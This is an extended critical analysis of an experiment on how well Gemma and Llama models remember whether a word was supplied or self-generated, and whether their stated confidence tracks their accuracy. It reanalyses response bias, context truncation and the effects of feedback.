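They were best at identifying the source of work they had done entirely alone. When they had used AI for the idea but written the sentence themselves, their odds of attributing the idea correctly were 95% lower. When they had used AI only for the sentence, the odds were 86% lower. Odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one, so accuracy fell by less than these percentages. For example, if people had correctly attributed 95% of the ideas when working alone (an invented figure), they would have correctly attributed about 49% and 73% in these two conditions. The odds of attributing the sentence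 correctly fell by 65% when they had used AI only for the idea and by 63% when they had used it only for the sentence. Using AI for both steps made up for part of the loss, probably because people had only one way of working to remember.

Confidence followed a similar pattern. People were most confident about work they had done alone and less confident when AI had been involved. They still overestimated their accuracy, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. This is a failure of calibration, but confidence was lower in the conditions where accuracy was lower, which in one respect counts against decoupling. These results don't settle how well confidence separated one person's right answers from their wrong ones. Citing earlier research, Zindulka and colleagues describe the link between confidence and accuracy as weak for source decisions in general.

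Zindulka and colleagues also describe an older experiment that more closely resembles the word-pair task. Landau and Marsh had people alternate between solving word puzzles and copying material from an experimenter. The participants later misattributed much of the material. People usually recognise what they have generated better than what they have only read, but generating it can make its source harder to remember when the two kinds of material are alike. Together with the results from Sanders and colleagues, this suggests that people might be too sure about the source of imagined words because they remember words they produced well, and that strong memory raises their confidence in whichever source they choose. None of these experiments tested the whole explanation.

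### How close the parallel is

The human evidence supports a more modest conclusion than the one Ranjan and colleagues draw. People's confidence about a source depends partly on things that have little to do with the source, so they make many confident errors. In most of this research, though, their confidence still gives some indication of whether they are right. The exceptions are narrow, and none of these studies found people reliably surer of their wrong attributions than of their right ones, as Llama 3.3 was with feedback.

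Language models' confidence in a source may also come from something other than memory of that source. In the word-pair experiment, they were slightly more confident when they had rated the two words as closely related, whether or not the attribution was right. A closer test would follow Sanders and colleagues' design by repeating some words later in the conversation, without any sign of their source, and checking whether the model's confidence in the source went up.

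The externalising bias is a looser parallel. After a delay, the language models labelled external items correctly more often than internal ones, which Ranjan and colleagues say is exactly what Johnson and Raye's framework predicts. But Johnson and Raye attribute the pattern in people to sensory detail, which the words in a model's context don't have. Most of the models also had a d' near zero without feedback, so a preference for answering "external" explains their higher score on external items without any difference in memory.

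The biggest difference between people and language models is what they can still consult when asked about a source. After a week, the participants in *The AI Memory Gap* had to rely on faded memories. With the chat log, they could have checked many of their answers. When a language model still has the whole conversation in its context, fading can't explain its source errors, and the human experiments offer little help in finding the cause.

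The comparison with people is much closer after a summary replaces the old messages, because the model may then have the item without its source, as people often do.

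## The word-pair experiment: accuracy and confidence after a delay

Ranjan and colleagues tested source memory with pairs of English words. They always supplied the first word. For external items, they also supplied the second word, and the model had to copy it. For internal items, they left the second word blank, and the model had to fill it with a single English word that hadn't come up before. Some of the original data appear in psychscanner's *Reality Monitoring Task*, which documents the experiment's software. Google's Gemma 3 12B copied "sweet" when given "sugar" with "sweet", and wrote "rough" when given "sandpaper" with a blank.

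After each pair, the model rates how closely the two words are related, from 0 to 100. At some point it also says whether the second word was "external" or "internal" and rates its confidence in that answer, from 1 ("not at all confident") to 6 ("highly confident").

The model writes the second word in its reply in both cases. "Sweet" also appears in the user's message, while "rough" appears only in the reply. A model that uses only its own replies can't distinguish the two cases. To answer correctly, it has to check the user's message for a blank.

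Ranjan and colleagues asked the source question in three formats. In the single-turn format, the model receives one pair in a new conversation and gives the word, the relatedness rating, the source and its confidence in one reply. In the trial-chain format, the same four requests come in four successive messages, and according to psychscanner the history doesn't carry over from one pair to the next. In the delayed format, which Ranjan and colleagues call episodic-chain, the model first works through 10 or 20 pairs, half external and half internal, with no source questions. New instructions then replace the old ones in the same conversation. The model sees only the first word of each pair, such as "sandpaper", and judges the source of the missing second word.

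The software accepted only short replies with fixed fields. In the delayed test, the only fields were the source and the confidence rating, so the models could not write out their reasoning or quote the earlier message before answering.

The six models were Gemma 3 with 12 billion and 27 billion parameters (a model's learned numbers), a "QAT" version of each that Google had trained to work at lower numerical precision, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 16x17B. Llama 4 is the largest, but it uses only some of its parameters for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. Ranjan and colleagues ran all the models on a computing cluster with Ollama, a program for running open models, and set the temperature to 0 so that each model always chose the most probable token.

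### One pair at a time

The first experiment used the single-turn and trial-chain formats. Each model judged 144 external and 144 internal items in each format, for a total of 3,456 judgments. The models labelled every internal item correctly, which required little memory because the blank was either in the message they were answering or a few messages back.

The models' accuracy on external items varied. Llama 3.3 got 94.4% right in the single-turn format and all of them in the trial-chain format, but Gemma 3 12B got only 47.9% right in the trial-chain format. The strongest predictor of an error was a failure to copy the supplied word, which Ranjan and colleagues call a reading hallucination. After a copying failure, the odds of a correct source answer were more than 40 times lower. Some of these errors may not be source errors, since a model that receives "sweet" and writes "candy" did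 produce "candy" itself.

The smallest model, Gemma 3 12B, miscopied 63% of the supplied words in the single-turn format but only 10% in the trial-chain format. One possible cause is the reply template in the single-turn instructions that Ranjan and colleagues published, which has placeholder text where the word should go. According to psychscanner's documentation, a model will echo the placeholder if the software also enforces the reply format, and an echoed placeholder would count as a copying failure. This warning comes from a tutorial that used a far smaller model, so the problem may not have affected Gemma. Anyone could check this in the published session records.

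Ranjan and colleagues conclude that source monitoring is largely intact when a model copies the word correctly. They base this on a regression that predicts 90.9% accuracy on correctly copied words for Gemma 3 12B and at least 95.2% for the other models with reliable estimates. In the raw counts, however, Gemma 3 12B gave the right source for only 67% of the words it had copied correctly. It was right on all 53 in the single-turn format, but on only 69 of 129 in the trial-chain format. So this model often got the source of a word wrong when the word was only a few messages back and it had nothing else to keep track of.

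Gemma 3 12B's confidence also became a worse guide to its accuracy, with gamma falling from 0.77 in the single-turn format to −0.28 in the trial-chain format. A change in the kind of errors it made may explain some of the fall. In the single-turn format, every source error followed a copying failure, and the models were generally less confident after failing to copy. In the trial-chain format, 60 of its 75 errors concerned words it had copied correctly, so for those 60 there was no copying failure to lower its confidence.

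Ranjan and colleagues pooled external and internal items when calculating gamma, which may also have exaggerated its fall. The models got all the internal items right but rated them slightly lower on average (5.51 against 5.77), which pulls gamma down. Ranjan and colleagues avoided this problem for type 2 AUC in this experiment by leaving out the internal items. But gamma was also negative for Gemma 3 12B's external items alone in the trial-chain format, so pooling can't explain the whole reversal.

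Across the six models, right answers still received higher confidence ratings than wrong ones after Ranjan and colleagues allowed for format, source, copying failures and differences between models.

### Accuracy after the delay

The second experiment used only the delayed format. It had 4,800 sessions and 72,000 source judgments, half of them with feedback on each answer. Without feedback, the models got 76.3% of external items and 38.5% of internal items right. Ranjan and colleagues describe this as a reversal, because internal items had been easier in the first experiment.

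Most of the new external advantage can arise without any difference in memory. The models labelled 38.5% of internal items "internal" and the other 61.5% "external". They also labelled 76.3% of external items "external". Each session had equal numbers of both kinds, so the models answered "external" about 69% of the time.

A model that ignored the conversation and answered "external" at random 69% of the time would get 69% of external items and 31% of internal items right. This gap of 38 percentage points is the same as in the experiment, because with two possible answers and equal numbers of both kinds of item, the gap depends only on how often the model gives each answer. The models' ability to tell the sources apart raises both scores by about 7 points, so it doesn't affect the gap.

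A demonstration in psychscanner's documentation shows an extreme case of the pattern. A 360-million-parameter model judged two external and two internal items in the single-turn format. It answered "external" with confidence 4 every time, so it scored 100% on external items and 0% on internal ones.

A preference for one answer can coexist with better memory for external items. For instance, the models might have remembered the source of some external items but no internal ones, and guessed whenever they didn't remember. To match the published averages, they would have had to guess "external" 61.5% of the time. Guessing alone would then have given them 61.5% on external items and 38.5% on internal ones, a gap of 23 points. So even on an assumption that strongly favours a memory advantage, 23 of the 38 points come from a preference for answering "external".

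The results for individual models make a general memory advantage less likely still. Most had a d' near zero, so they could hardly tell the two sources apart. Llama 3.3 was the notable exception, with a d' of 2.01 after 10 pairs and 1.62 after 20. The six models answered 57.4% correctly overall. A model with Llama 3.3's d' and no preference for either source would get roughly 82% right, so the other five would average only about 52% or 53%.

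Internal and external items were equally frequent in Ranjan and colleagues' sessions. For a model with a d' near zero, a preference for the external source would raise accuracy on external items and lower it on internal items by the same amount. Their suggestion that such a model can still score above chance by favouring the more frequent source therefore does not apply to these sessions.

The most extreme case was the QAT version of Gemma 3 27B, the model whose gamma was never defined for internal items without feedback. It nearly always got all of a session's internal items wrong, and otherwise got them all right. This looks more like settling on one answer for the whole session than like remembering some words and forgetting others.

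The design of the test may have encouraged the answer "external". The model sees only the first word of each pair, and the experimenters had supplied all of the first words. If a model judges the source of the word it sees instead of the missing second word, it answers "external" every time. The instructions ask about the second word, but their wording is terse and rather confusing. Showing the second word at the test would check for this mistake.

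Ranjan and colleagues also balanced the order of the two options, listing "external" first in half of the sessions and "internal" first in the other half. In the first experiment, listing "internal" first cut the odds of a correct answer on external items by about 43%. In the second, the order had no reliable effect on accuracy, but that analysis pooled internal and external items. If listing "internal" first made models choose it more often, accuracy would rise on internal items and fall on external ones, and the pooled accuracy would hardly change. Because the order was balanced, it can't explain the general preference for "external".

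Copying failures explain much less after the delay. Without feedback, the models gave the right source for 79.1% of external words they had copied correctly and 67.9% of those they hadn't. From these averages, they seem to have miscopied about a quarter of external words, which is a lot for such a simple instruction, though Llama 3.3 almost never did. Even when the models copied correctly, they didn't regain the high accuracy of the first experiment. Copying failures also can't explain errors on internal items, where the model has nothing to copy.

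### Confidence after the delay

The choice of model had by far the largest effect on the confidence rating. Ranjan and colleagues estimated each model's odds of giving a higher rating relative to those of Gemma 3 12B. These relative odds ranged from 0.44 for Llama 4 to 17.85 for the QAT version of Gemma 3 27B. The table compares them with the odds of a correct source answer. Both columns cover sessions with and without feedback.

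| Model | Odds of a correct source answer | Odds of a higher confidence rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 12B QAT | 1.22 | 1.73 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.61 | 9.20 |
| Gemma 3 27B QAT | 1.48 | 17.85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.53 | 2.52 |
| Llama 4 16x17B | 1.46 | 0.44 |

Llama 3.3's odds of being right were about three times those of the QAT version of Gemma 3 27B, but the Gemma model's odds of giving a higher rating were about seven times Llama 3.3's. The Gemma model and Llama 4 had the most similar accuracy of any two models in the table but were at opposite ends of the confidence range. Llama 4 never gave a 6 in 12,000 judgments, and the Gemma model gave a 1 only three times. Someone comparing these two models' ratings would learn about their rating habits but almost nothing about which one to trust.

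Over the whole experiment, a model's confidence ratings didn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones, which is what matters to a user who has only one model. Being right raised the odds of a higher rating by an estimated 3%, which isn't statistically significant (p = .063). The order of the options and the relatedness of the words both had larger effects. Listing "internal" first of the two options raised the odds by 14%, and a pair that the model had rated 50 points higher for relatedness had about 70% higher odds.

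Ranjan and colleagues also compared right and wrong answers within each session, which removes differences between models. In the 4,519 sessions that had both, the average rating was 0.001 points higher for right answers on the six-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.011 to 0.013. An interval this narrow rules out any overall difference large enough to be useful.

That average combines two small effects in opposite directions, a gap of +0.06 points without feedback and −0.06 with it. The 3% estimate has the same problem, because the regression behind it assumed that being right affected confidence equally with and without feedback. The result for the delay alone is therefore +0.06, which is statistically significant but too small to be of practical use. If a model's wrong answers had an average rating of 4.50, its right answers would average 4.56.

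The statistical significance should be treated with some caution. At temperature 0, a model that receives the same text twice should give nearly the same answers, so the 200 sessions in each condition are independent only to the extent that their prompts differ. Ranjan and colleagues say that they randomised the order of the pairs and gave the models no personas, whereas psychscanner's documentation describes part of the data as coming from 100 "LLM-personas". That may be a loose term for simulated participants, since the tutorial's settings turn personas off. If many sessions shared long stretches of text, the published intervals understate the real uncertainty.

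#### No evidence or unused evidence

A model with a d' of zero has no evidence about the source to base its confidence on. For most of the models, this lack of evidence could explain both the poor source judgments and the uninformative ratings, so the absence of a useful gap doesn't necessarily mean that confidence failed to reflect the evidence available. An ideal observer with no evidence would still give low ratings throughout. The high ratings from the QAT version of Gemma 3 27B are therefore a calibration failure, whether or not its ratings could have been any better at identifying its errors.

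If a model's confidence were no longer related to its accuracy after a delay, that would clearly be a separate failure only in Llama 3.3, because that model had evidence about the source.

Ranjan and colleagues also report that gamma was much higher for external items than for internal ones. They interpret this as better metacognition about external items, but a simpler explanation is that the model is more confident whenever it answers "external". A model that cannot tell the sources apart might rate every "external" answer 5 and every "internal" answer 4. On external items, its right answers would get a 5 and its wrong ones a 4, so gamma would be 1. On internal items, its right answers would get a 4 and its wrong ones a 5, so gamma would be −1. Its metacognition would look perfect on external items and the reverse on internal ones, even though its ratings depend only on which answer it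 gave. Comparing the average confidence of "external" and "internal" answers would show how much of the difference in gamma comes from this.

### Was memory load the cause?

Ranjan and colleagues write that confidence and accuracy decouple "under memory load". The experiment varied load in two ways, and neither strongly supports that phrase.

The delay varied only between two different experiments. In the first, the model judged a word from a pair it had just seen, in a conversation about that pair alone. In the second, it saw only the first word and had to find the pair among 10 or 20 before it could judge the second word. The instructions also changed between seeing the pairs and judging them. The results could have changed because of the delay, the number of pairs, the missing second word or the new instructions. Asking the delayed question in the same words immediately after a single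 pair would help separate these causes, as would placing unrelated text between the pair and the question.

Doubling the number of pairs is a fairer comparison because the rest of the task stayed the same. It probably also lengthened the delay. In psychscanner's demonstration word lists, the test follows the original order of the pairs, so in a session with n pairs, each question comes n exchanges after its pair.

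Without feedback, the doubling changed little. It lowered the odds of a correct answer by about 4% for external items, which wasn't statistically significant. For internal items, it lowered the odds by about 12%, or about 3 percentage points at the average score. Confidence fell slightly for external items and rose slightly for internal ones.

Llama 3.3's results are better evidence of an effect on accuracy. Its d' fell from 2.01 to 1.62 when the number of pairs doubled. The fall is more convincing because the correction for perfect scores allows a higher maximum d' in longer sessions. The other models discriminated poorly between sources even with fewer pairs, so averages over all six could easily hide a harmful effect of load.

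Without feedback, gamma didn't get worse when the number of pairs doubled, and for external items it improved. More pairs were associated with worse gamma only when combined with feedback. The experiment therefore shows that confidence was nearly uninformative in a delayed test, but it doesn't show that adding pairs made confidence less informative.

### Whether the models still had the word pairs

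The delayed test requires the whole conversation to still be in the model's context window when the questions come. Ranjan and colleagues used Ollama's default context length. If a session grew longer than that, Ollama could have removed early word pairs before the model was asked about them, leaving it to guess.

Version 0.6.7 raised the default from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens, as tidely notes in *ollama*. Ollama's *Context length* lists the current defaults, which range from about 4,000 to 256,000 tokens depending on the graphics card's memory. These arrived with version 0.15.5, according to the release notes reposted in *chore(deps): update dependency ollama/ollama to v0.15.5*.

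The only original data file with a known date, for Gemma 3 12B without feedback, is stamped 1 November 2025. If the cluster was running Ollama 0.6.7 or later, but earlier than 0.15.5, the default context length for that file was 4,096 tokens. An older version would have had a default of 2,048, and version 0.15.5 or later on large graphics cards could have had a much higher one. A reply to joelam33-coder in *Ollama truncating input prompt context size* blames the 4,096-token default for cutting a user's prompts.

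The rest of the software wouldn't have prevented the loss. psychscanner's *Configuration Reference* describes a default that keeps every message, and the package passes its settings straight to the model, but the tutorial versions of the experiment set only the temperature, not the context length. According to comments in an older version of Ollama's source code, when a conversation is too long, the program keeps the system message and the latest message and removes others until the rest fits. Gemma 3 12B can handle much more text, as Ollama's *new model scheduling* runs it with a context length of 128,000 tokens.

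The published prompts allow a rough estimate of session length. A pair and the model's reply take up about 50 tokens, and a source question with its answer takes up about 35. Feedback adds somewhat more than 100 tokens to each exchange. The estimates below also allow 500 to 1,000 tokens for instructions, counting one set at a time.

| Session | Approximate length at the end | Fits in 2,048 tokens | Fits in 4,096 tokens |
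|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pairs, no feedback | 1,500 | Yes | Yes |
| 20 pairs, no feedback | 2,400 | Probably not | Yes |
| 10 pairs, with feedback | 4,000 | No | Borderline |
| 20 pairs, with feedback | 7,000 | No | No |

If the default was 4,096, the sessions without feedback probably fitted. Llama 3.3's d' of 2.01 supports this for the shorter ones, because it could not have scored that high if most of the pairs had been missing. The other models' sessions were about as long, so truncation is an unlikely explanation for their near-zero d' after 10 pairs, unless they ran on an installation with different settings.

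The long sessions with feedback are more doubtful. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, they would have lost early pairs, and more of them as the test went on. Llama 4's accuracy rose steadily during the short sessions with feedback but fell sharply during the long ones. Truncation could explain that pattern, but so could other things, and not all the models' accuracy declined.

Nobody has shown whether truncation happened. Ranjan and colleagues don't give the Ollama version or the context length each model actually had. Ollama's documentation describes a command that displays a running model's context length, and repeating a few long sessions with a larger fixed length would settle the question.

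### The choice of models

Google and Meta released the six models between December 2024 and April 2025, so all were more than a year old when the results appeared in July 2026. Ranjan and colleagues acknowledge that two model families can't represent current systems in general. One advantage of using open models is that other researchers can run the same ones and control exactly what text the models receive, which many commercial services don't allow.

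Ranjan and colleagues suggest that the number of parameters a model uses at once matters more for source memory than its total number. Their evidence is that Llama 4, the largest model, did about as well as the much smaller Gemma 3 27B, while Llama 3.3, which uses all of its 70 billion parameters for each token, did much better. But Llama 4 was the only mixture-of-experts model, and it differed from the others in its training as well as its design. Meta might have trained Llama 3.3 in a way that suited the task.

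The only newer model with published results on the delayed task seems to be gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. In May 2026, it completed one session of 10 pairs in psychscanner's *Reality Monitoring Task with Feedback*, got all ten sources right and gave a confidence of 6 every time. Guessing between the two answers would produce a perfect score only about once in a thousand sessions, so the model could evidently tell the sources apart.

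gpt-oss-120b made no errors in this session, so we can't tell whether its confidence would have dropped when it was wrong. The session also differed from the main experiment in ways that could have helped the model. The service that ran it allowed about 131,000 tokens of input, far more than the session needed, and gpt-oss-120b can reason before it answers. Giving Gemma and Llama the same room to reason, and a context length known to hold the whole session, would show how much of their failure came from the test conditions.

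## Does confidence get worse as source discrimination improves?

Half of the delayed sessions included feedback, in which the software marked each answer and gave the model the mark with the next word. In those sessions, Llama 3.3 became better at telling the sources apart while its confidence became a worse guide to its answers. Ranjan and colleagues base much of their warning about stated confidence on this result, which comes from the sessions with 10 word pairs.

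### What the feedback contained

Each piece of feedback from the software had three parts. During the word pairs, the first part indicated whether the model had copied the supplied word correctly or, where there was a blank, whether its own word was new. During the source questions, the first part indicated whether the model's answer was right and which source was correct. The second part confirmed that the model's rating was on the scale, and the third gave an overall verdict. Extra sentences in the instructions asked the model to use the feedback to do better.

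Ranjan and colleagues meant the feedback on the pairs to concern only copying and word choice, but its wording also revealed the source. In an example from psychscanner, the model fills the blank after "sandpaper" with "velvet", and the next message contains the words "Last trial was an imagined trial type". When the user supplies the word, the feedback labels the pair "perceived". A model could therefore answer a later source question by finding this label, without checking whether the user's message had contained a blank. The sessions without feedback had no such labels, so Llama 3.3 may have improved because the conversation contained more evidence of the source, rather than because it learned from its mistakes.

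The feedback contained almost nothing about confidence. The software checked only that the rating lay between 1 and 6, which it always did. A model that gave a wrong answer with a confidence of 6 would receive "INCORRECT" for the source and "CORRECT" for the rating. Ranjan and colleagues suggest that receiving only a right-or-wrong mark may explain why feedback changed the models' confidence without making it more accurate. They compare the models with weather forecasters, who check their forecasts against the weather every day and are exceptionally well calibrated.

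### Average accuracy with feedback

On average across the six models, feedback made the two kinds of item equally hard. The first two rows below are the published averages, and the other rows are calculated from them.

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Internal items right | 38.5% | 56.7% |
| External items right | 76.3% | 56.5% |
| All items right | 57.4% | 56.6% |
| Answers of "external" | 69% | 50% |

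The models gained 18 points on internal items and lost 20 on external ones, so feedback removed their preference for "external" but didn't make them more accurate overall. A shift in criterion alone would produce nearly the same averages, so they don't support Ranjan and colleagues' interpretation that the smaller gap shows feedback also improved the models' judgments of internal items. The averages also hide large differences between models, some of which improved while others got worse.

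Feedback also made copying failures more common, multiplying the odds of miscopying a supplied word by 3.7 in sessions with 10 pairs and by about 5.7 in sessions with 20. Judging from the published averages, the models miscopied roughly half of the external words with feedback and about a quarter without it. Llama 3.3 was again an exception.

With feedback, the models gave the right source for 53.4% of the external words they had copied correctly and 58.8% of those they had miscopied. Models that miscopied more may have answered "external" more often, so this difference doesn't show that miscopying helped. Miscopying does make the feedback harder to interpret, because the software marked "internal" as wrong even when the model had replaced the supplied word with one of its own.

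### Llama 3.3's better answers and worse confidence

Without feedback, Llama 3.3 had an average d' of 2.01 in the sessions with 10 pairs. With feedback, its d' rose to 2.28, but its type 2 AUC fell below chance, to 0.34, so its right answers tended to have lower confidence ratings than its wrong ones. An ideal observer with the same d' would have a type 2 AUC above 0.8.

The improvement in d' is less certain than the low AUC. The average d' has a standard error of 0.11 without feedback and 0.04 with it. If feedback had no effect, a difference at least as large as the observed 0.27, in either direction, would occur about 2 times in 100. That is reasonable evidence if this was a single planned comparison, but weaker if it was picked out of many. The AUC of 0.34 has a standard error of 0.02, which puts it about eight standard errors below 0.5. Both calculations assume that the 200 sessions were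 independent, which is doubtful at temperature 0.

#### How few errors the AUC depends on

Each of these sessions had only five internal and five external items. With the usual correction for perfect scores, a flawless session counts as 5.5 hits out of 6 and 0.5 false alarms out of 6:

d' = z(0.917) − z(0.083) = 1.38 + 1.38 = 2.77

One error lowers this to 2.06. Llama 3.3's average of 2.28 lies between those two values, so its typical session with feedback had one error or none. Since a session with an error can't score above 2.06, at least 31% of the sessions must have been flawless. Type 2 AUC is undefined for a flawless session, so the 0.34 comes only from the other sessions, many of which probably had one wrong answer in ten.

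Without feedback, d' varied widely from session to session. The standard error of 0.11 across 200 sessions implies a standard deviation of about 1.6, even though d' can't exceed 2.77. An average of 2.01 with that much spread is possible only if at least half of the sessions were flawless and some had a d' well below zero. With feedback, the standard deviation fell to about 0.6, which suggests that feedback raised the average mainly by preventing very bad sessions rather than by making a typical session slightly better.

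The fall in AUC with feedback may partly reflect a change in which sessions Ranjan and colleagues could include. Without feedback, the average AUC comes from the minority of sessions in which Llama 3.3 made errors, and it often made several errors in a session. With feedback, the average comes mostly from sessions in which the model made only one or two errors. Ranjan and colleagues also left out sessions with constant ratings.

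Other studies of confidence use many more answers. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) calculates type 2 AUC from about 1,500 exam questions for most of its 33 models. Only 518 usable answers remained for gpt-oss-120b, and the paper advises against interpreting that model's results by subject.

Even in a large sample, the AUC can depend on a small share of the answers. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), small models gave nearly every answer the top confidence rating, and AUCs between 0.53 and 0.68 depended on the 3% to 13% of answers rated lower.

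A short session with one error gives a very coarse AUC, but averaging over a hundred such sessions can still reveal a real tendency. Interpreting that tendency is harder, because an AUC below 0.5 can arise in more than one way.

#### Lower confidence after an error

A sensible reaction to feedback can produce a low type 2 AUC. Suppose a model answers ten questions, rating its confidence 6 until the software marks an answer wrong and 5 after that. If only the third answer is wrong, two right answers tie with it and seven have lower ratings, so the type 2 AUC is 1/9, or 0.11. The AUC is low because the model became more cautious only after the mistake, which kept its higher rating.

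*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) describes a related pitfall in research on reasoning. If each attempt at a problem is scored by the success rate of the model's other attempts at it, every wrong attempt scores higher than every right one, because a wrong attempt has one more success among the others. A score can therefore have a low AUC without containing any misleading judgment about individual answers.

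Some of the published results fit this explanation. Feedback lowered confidence on average, and Llama 3.3's accuracy rose during the short sessions, so its errors tended to come early. But greater caution after an error should also lower gamma among the external items, and Llama 3.3's gamma for those items rose with feedback. Caution therefore can't easily explain the whole result.

Comparing only answers at the same point in a session could rule it out. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) does this for AI agents by comparing confidence between successful and failed attempts at the same step of the same task.

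### Pooling internal and external items

In a figure caption, Ranjan and colleagues attribute Llama 3.3's low AUC to differences in confidence between the two sources rather than to poor calibration within a source. As evidence, they point to the rise in gamma for its external items. Their discussion is less careful and describes the same result as a collapse of metacognitive sensitivity.

They avoided this kind of pooling in their first experiment by calculating type 2 AUC from external items only, but for the delayed test they calculated it over all items.

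The same difficulty appears in research on other kinds of confidence. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) scores repeated attempts at reasoning questions by the model's certainty about its tokens. One of these scores separates right from wrong attempts with an AUC of 0.583 when the attempts are at the same question and 0.801 when they are at different questions. The pooled AUC is 0.799 because about 99% of the pairs come from different questions. The score is much better at telling easy questions from hard ones than at finding the failed attempts at a given question.

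*Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns that pooling can also reverse the ranking of two methods. It relates this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found within every group reverses when the groups are combined.

In these examples, pooling makes confidence look more informative because models tend to be surer about easy questions. Pooling makes confidence look less informative when the group with more errors also has higher confidence. With feedback, in sessions with 10 pairs, the odds of a higher confidence rating across the six models were about a third lower for internal items than for external ones. Without feedback, the odds were about 10% higher for internal items. If Llama 3.3 followed this pattern and made its errors on external items, the change could have pulled its pooled AUC below 0.5.

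#### An example with ten answers

Suppose a model correctly calls five internal words "internal" and rates each answer 4. It correctly calls four external words "external", with ratings of 6, 6, 5 and 5, and wrongly calls the fifth external word "internal", with a rating of 5. Its d' is 2.06. The AUC depends on which right answers one compares with the error:

- Over all ten answers, the error ranks below two right answers, ties with two and ranks above five. The AUC is (2 + 1)/9 = 0.33.
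- Among the true external items, it ranks below two right answers and ties with two. The AUC is (2 + 1)/4 = 0.75.
- Among the answers of "internal", it ranks above all five right ones. The AUC is 0.

The pooled figure is a weighted average, as *It's the Problem, Not the Path* shows for problems and attempts. Here, 4 of the 9 pairs compare the error with another external item and 5 compare it with an internal item:

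0.33 = (4/9) × 0.75 + (5/9) × 0

The same formula gives a rough idea of what an AUC of 0.34 would require. If a session has one error and the ratings carry no information within a source, the within-source part is 0.5 and the between-source part has to be about 0.21. The better the ratings are within a source, the lower the between-source part has to be.

The 0.75 is of little use to someone reading the model's answers. It compares the error only with other external items, and a reader who sees only the answer "internal" and its rating can't tell which items are external. The relevant figure is therefore the AUC among answers of "internal", which is 0 in this session because the wrong answer has a higher rating than any of the right ones.

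The pooled 0.33 is the relevant figure for a program that applies one confidence cut-off to every answer. With a cut-off of 5, the program accepts four right answers and the one wrong answer, so 80% of the answers it accepts are right. If it accepted every answer, 90% would be right.

#### A simpler habit with a similar result

A low pooled AUC doesn't always mean a reader would be misled in this way. Suppose another model rates every "external" answer 5 and every "internal" answer 4. It gets all five external words right but calls one of the five internal words "external". Its d' is also 2.06. The table compares the two sessions.

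| Answers compared | AUC when an external word is called "internal" | AUC when an internal word is called "external" |
|---|---|---|
| All ten answers | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| True external items | 0.75 | Undefined |
| True internal items | Undefined | 0 |
| Answers of "external" | Undefined | 0.50 |
| Answers of "internal" | 0 | Undefined |

The model in the last column is more confident in one of the two answers. Once the reader knows that the answer is "external", the rating doesn't help show whether it is correct, but higher ratings don't go with lower accuracy. A program could avoid most of the harm by using a separate confidence cut-off for each answer.

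This habit could explain both of Llama 3.3's results. It would put the pooled AUC below 0.5 if most of the model's errors were internal words it called "external". It would also give a gamma of 1 for external items in the occasional session where the model called an external word "internal". The rise in gamma is therefore weak evidence that Llama 3.3 got better at judging its individual answers.

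The published averages can't show which of the two sessions is closer to what Llama 3.3 did. An AUC for each answer would distinguish the two cases, and anyone could calculate it from the session records, but Ranjan and colleagues don't report it.

### Gemma 3 12B's reversed answers

Feedback had a very different effect on Gemma 3 12B. In sessions with 10 pairs, its average d' turned negative (−0.95). It tended to call internal words "external" and vice versa, and got only about three in ten answers right. Ranjan and colleagues describe this as a systematic reversal rather than a loss of discrimination. A model with no information about the source would have a d' near zero, so Gemma's answers must have been related to the source somehow. Someone who knew about the reversal could flip every answer and do fairly well.

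Ranjan and colleagues think feedback disrupted the model's link between evidence and answer. The model might, for example, have confused the labels, because the feedback on the pairs used "imagined" and "perceived" while the source questions used "internal" and "external".

The model could also have reversed its answers without remembering any sources. Each new question came in the same message as the feedback on the previous answer, which named the correct source. Suppose the model just repeated the source it had last seen named. In the word list that psychscanner documents for sessions with 10 pairs, the questions follow this order:

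internal, external, internal, external, external, internal, internal, external, internal, external

The source usually changes from one question to the next, so a model that answered with the previous question's source would get only 2 of the final 9 questions right. Its d' would be −0.88 if it got the first question right and −1.35 if it didn't. Gemma 3 12B's average of −0.95 lies between these values. On this list, the repeating model's running accuracy would fall quickly and then partly recover, which matches how Ranjan and colleagues describe Gemma 3 12B's sessions with feedback.

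Whether this happened depends on the order of the questions in the main experiment. Ranjan and colleagues say they randomised the pairs. In a random order with five items of each kind, the next source matches the previous one in 4 of 9 cases, so a model that repeated the previous source would score only slightly below chance.

But Gemma 3 12B's d' varied less between sessions than expected if its answers were independent. The standard error of 0.02 implies a standard deviation of about 0.3 between sessions, while independent answers with the same accuracy would give about 0.75. Many sessions may therefore have shared an order, or the model may have behaved very regularly for some other reason. Checking each answer against the feedback just before it would test the idea directly.

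Gemma 3 12B's accuracy fell, so it isn't an example of accuracy improving while confidence gets worse. Its results show that marking a model's answers can leave its source judgments less accurate than guessing. Confidence ratings can't correct these judgments unless they happen to be lower for the reversed answers.

### How large and how general the effect is

The other results on feedback don't establish a general pattern. In the regression on gamma, feedback lowered metacognitive sensitivity by 3.22 on the stretched scale. This is more than the distance from zero to a gamma of 0.99, which is 2.65 on that scale, but the size of the drop mostly reflects how the scale treats values at or near 1 and −1. Over half of the gamma values were also undefined, and the share varied with the model, the session length, the source and whether there was feedback. The regression therefore compares conditions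 after different sets of sessions have dropped out.

Gamma for external items fell most in the Gemma models, especially the QAT version of Gemma 3 27B. Without feedback, gamma in these models may have reflected mainly which answer they preferred and how they rated it, and feedback changed both. Gamma could therefore have fallen even if the models had no insight to begin with.

On average, right answers were rated 0.06 points higher than wrong ones without feedback and 0.06 points lower with it, a very small change. Neither gap is large enough to help or mislead a reader much, though Ranjan and colleagues describe the change as feedback inverting the link between confidence and accuracy. The comparison also pools internal and external items, so a difference in confidence between the two sources could contribute to the gaps.

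Llama 3.3's AUC of 0.34 is a far larger effect than that average. It is also the only case in which Ranjan and colleagues report better source discrimination together with below-chance sensitivity. The figures are for sessions with 10 pairs. With 20 pairs and feedback, the model told the sources apart less well. The result therefore shows that better source judgments don't always bring more useful confidence, but it isn't evidence that improvement generally makes confidence worse.

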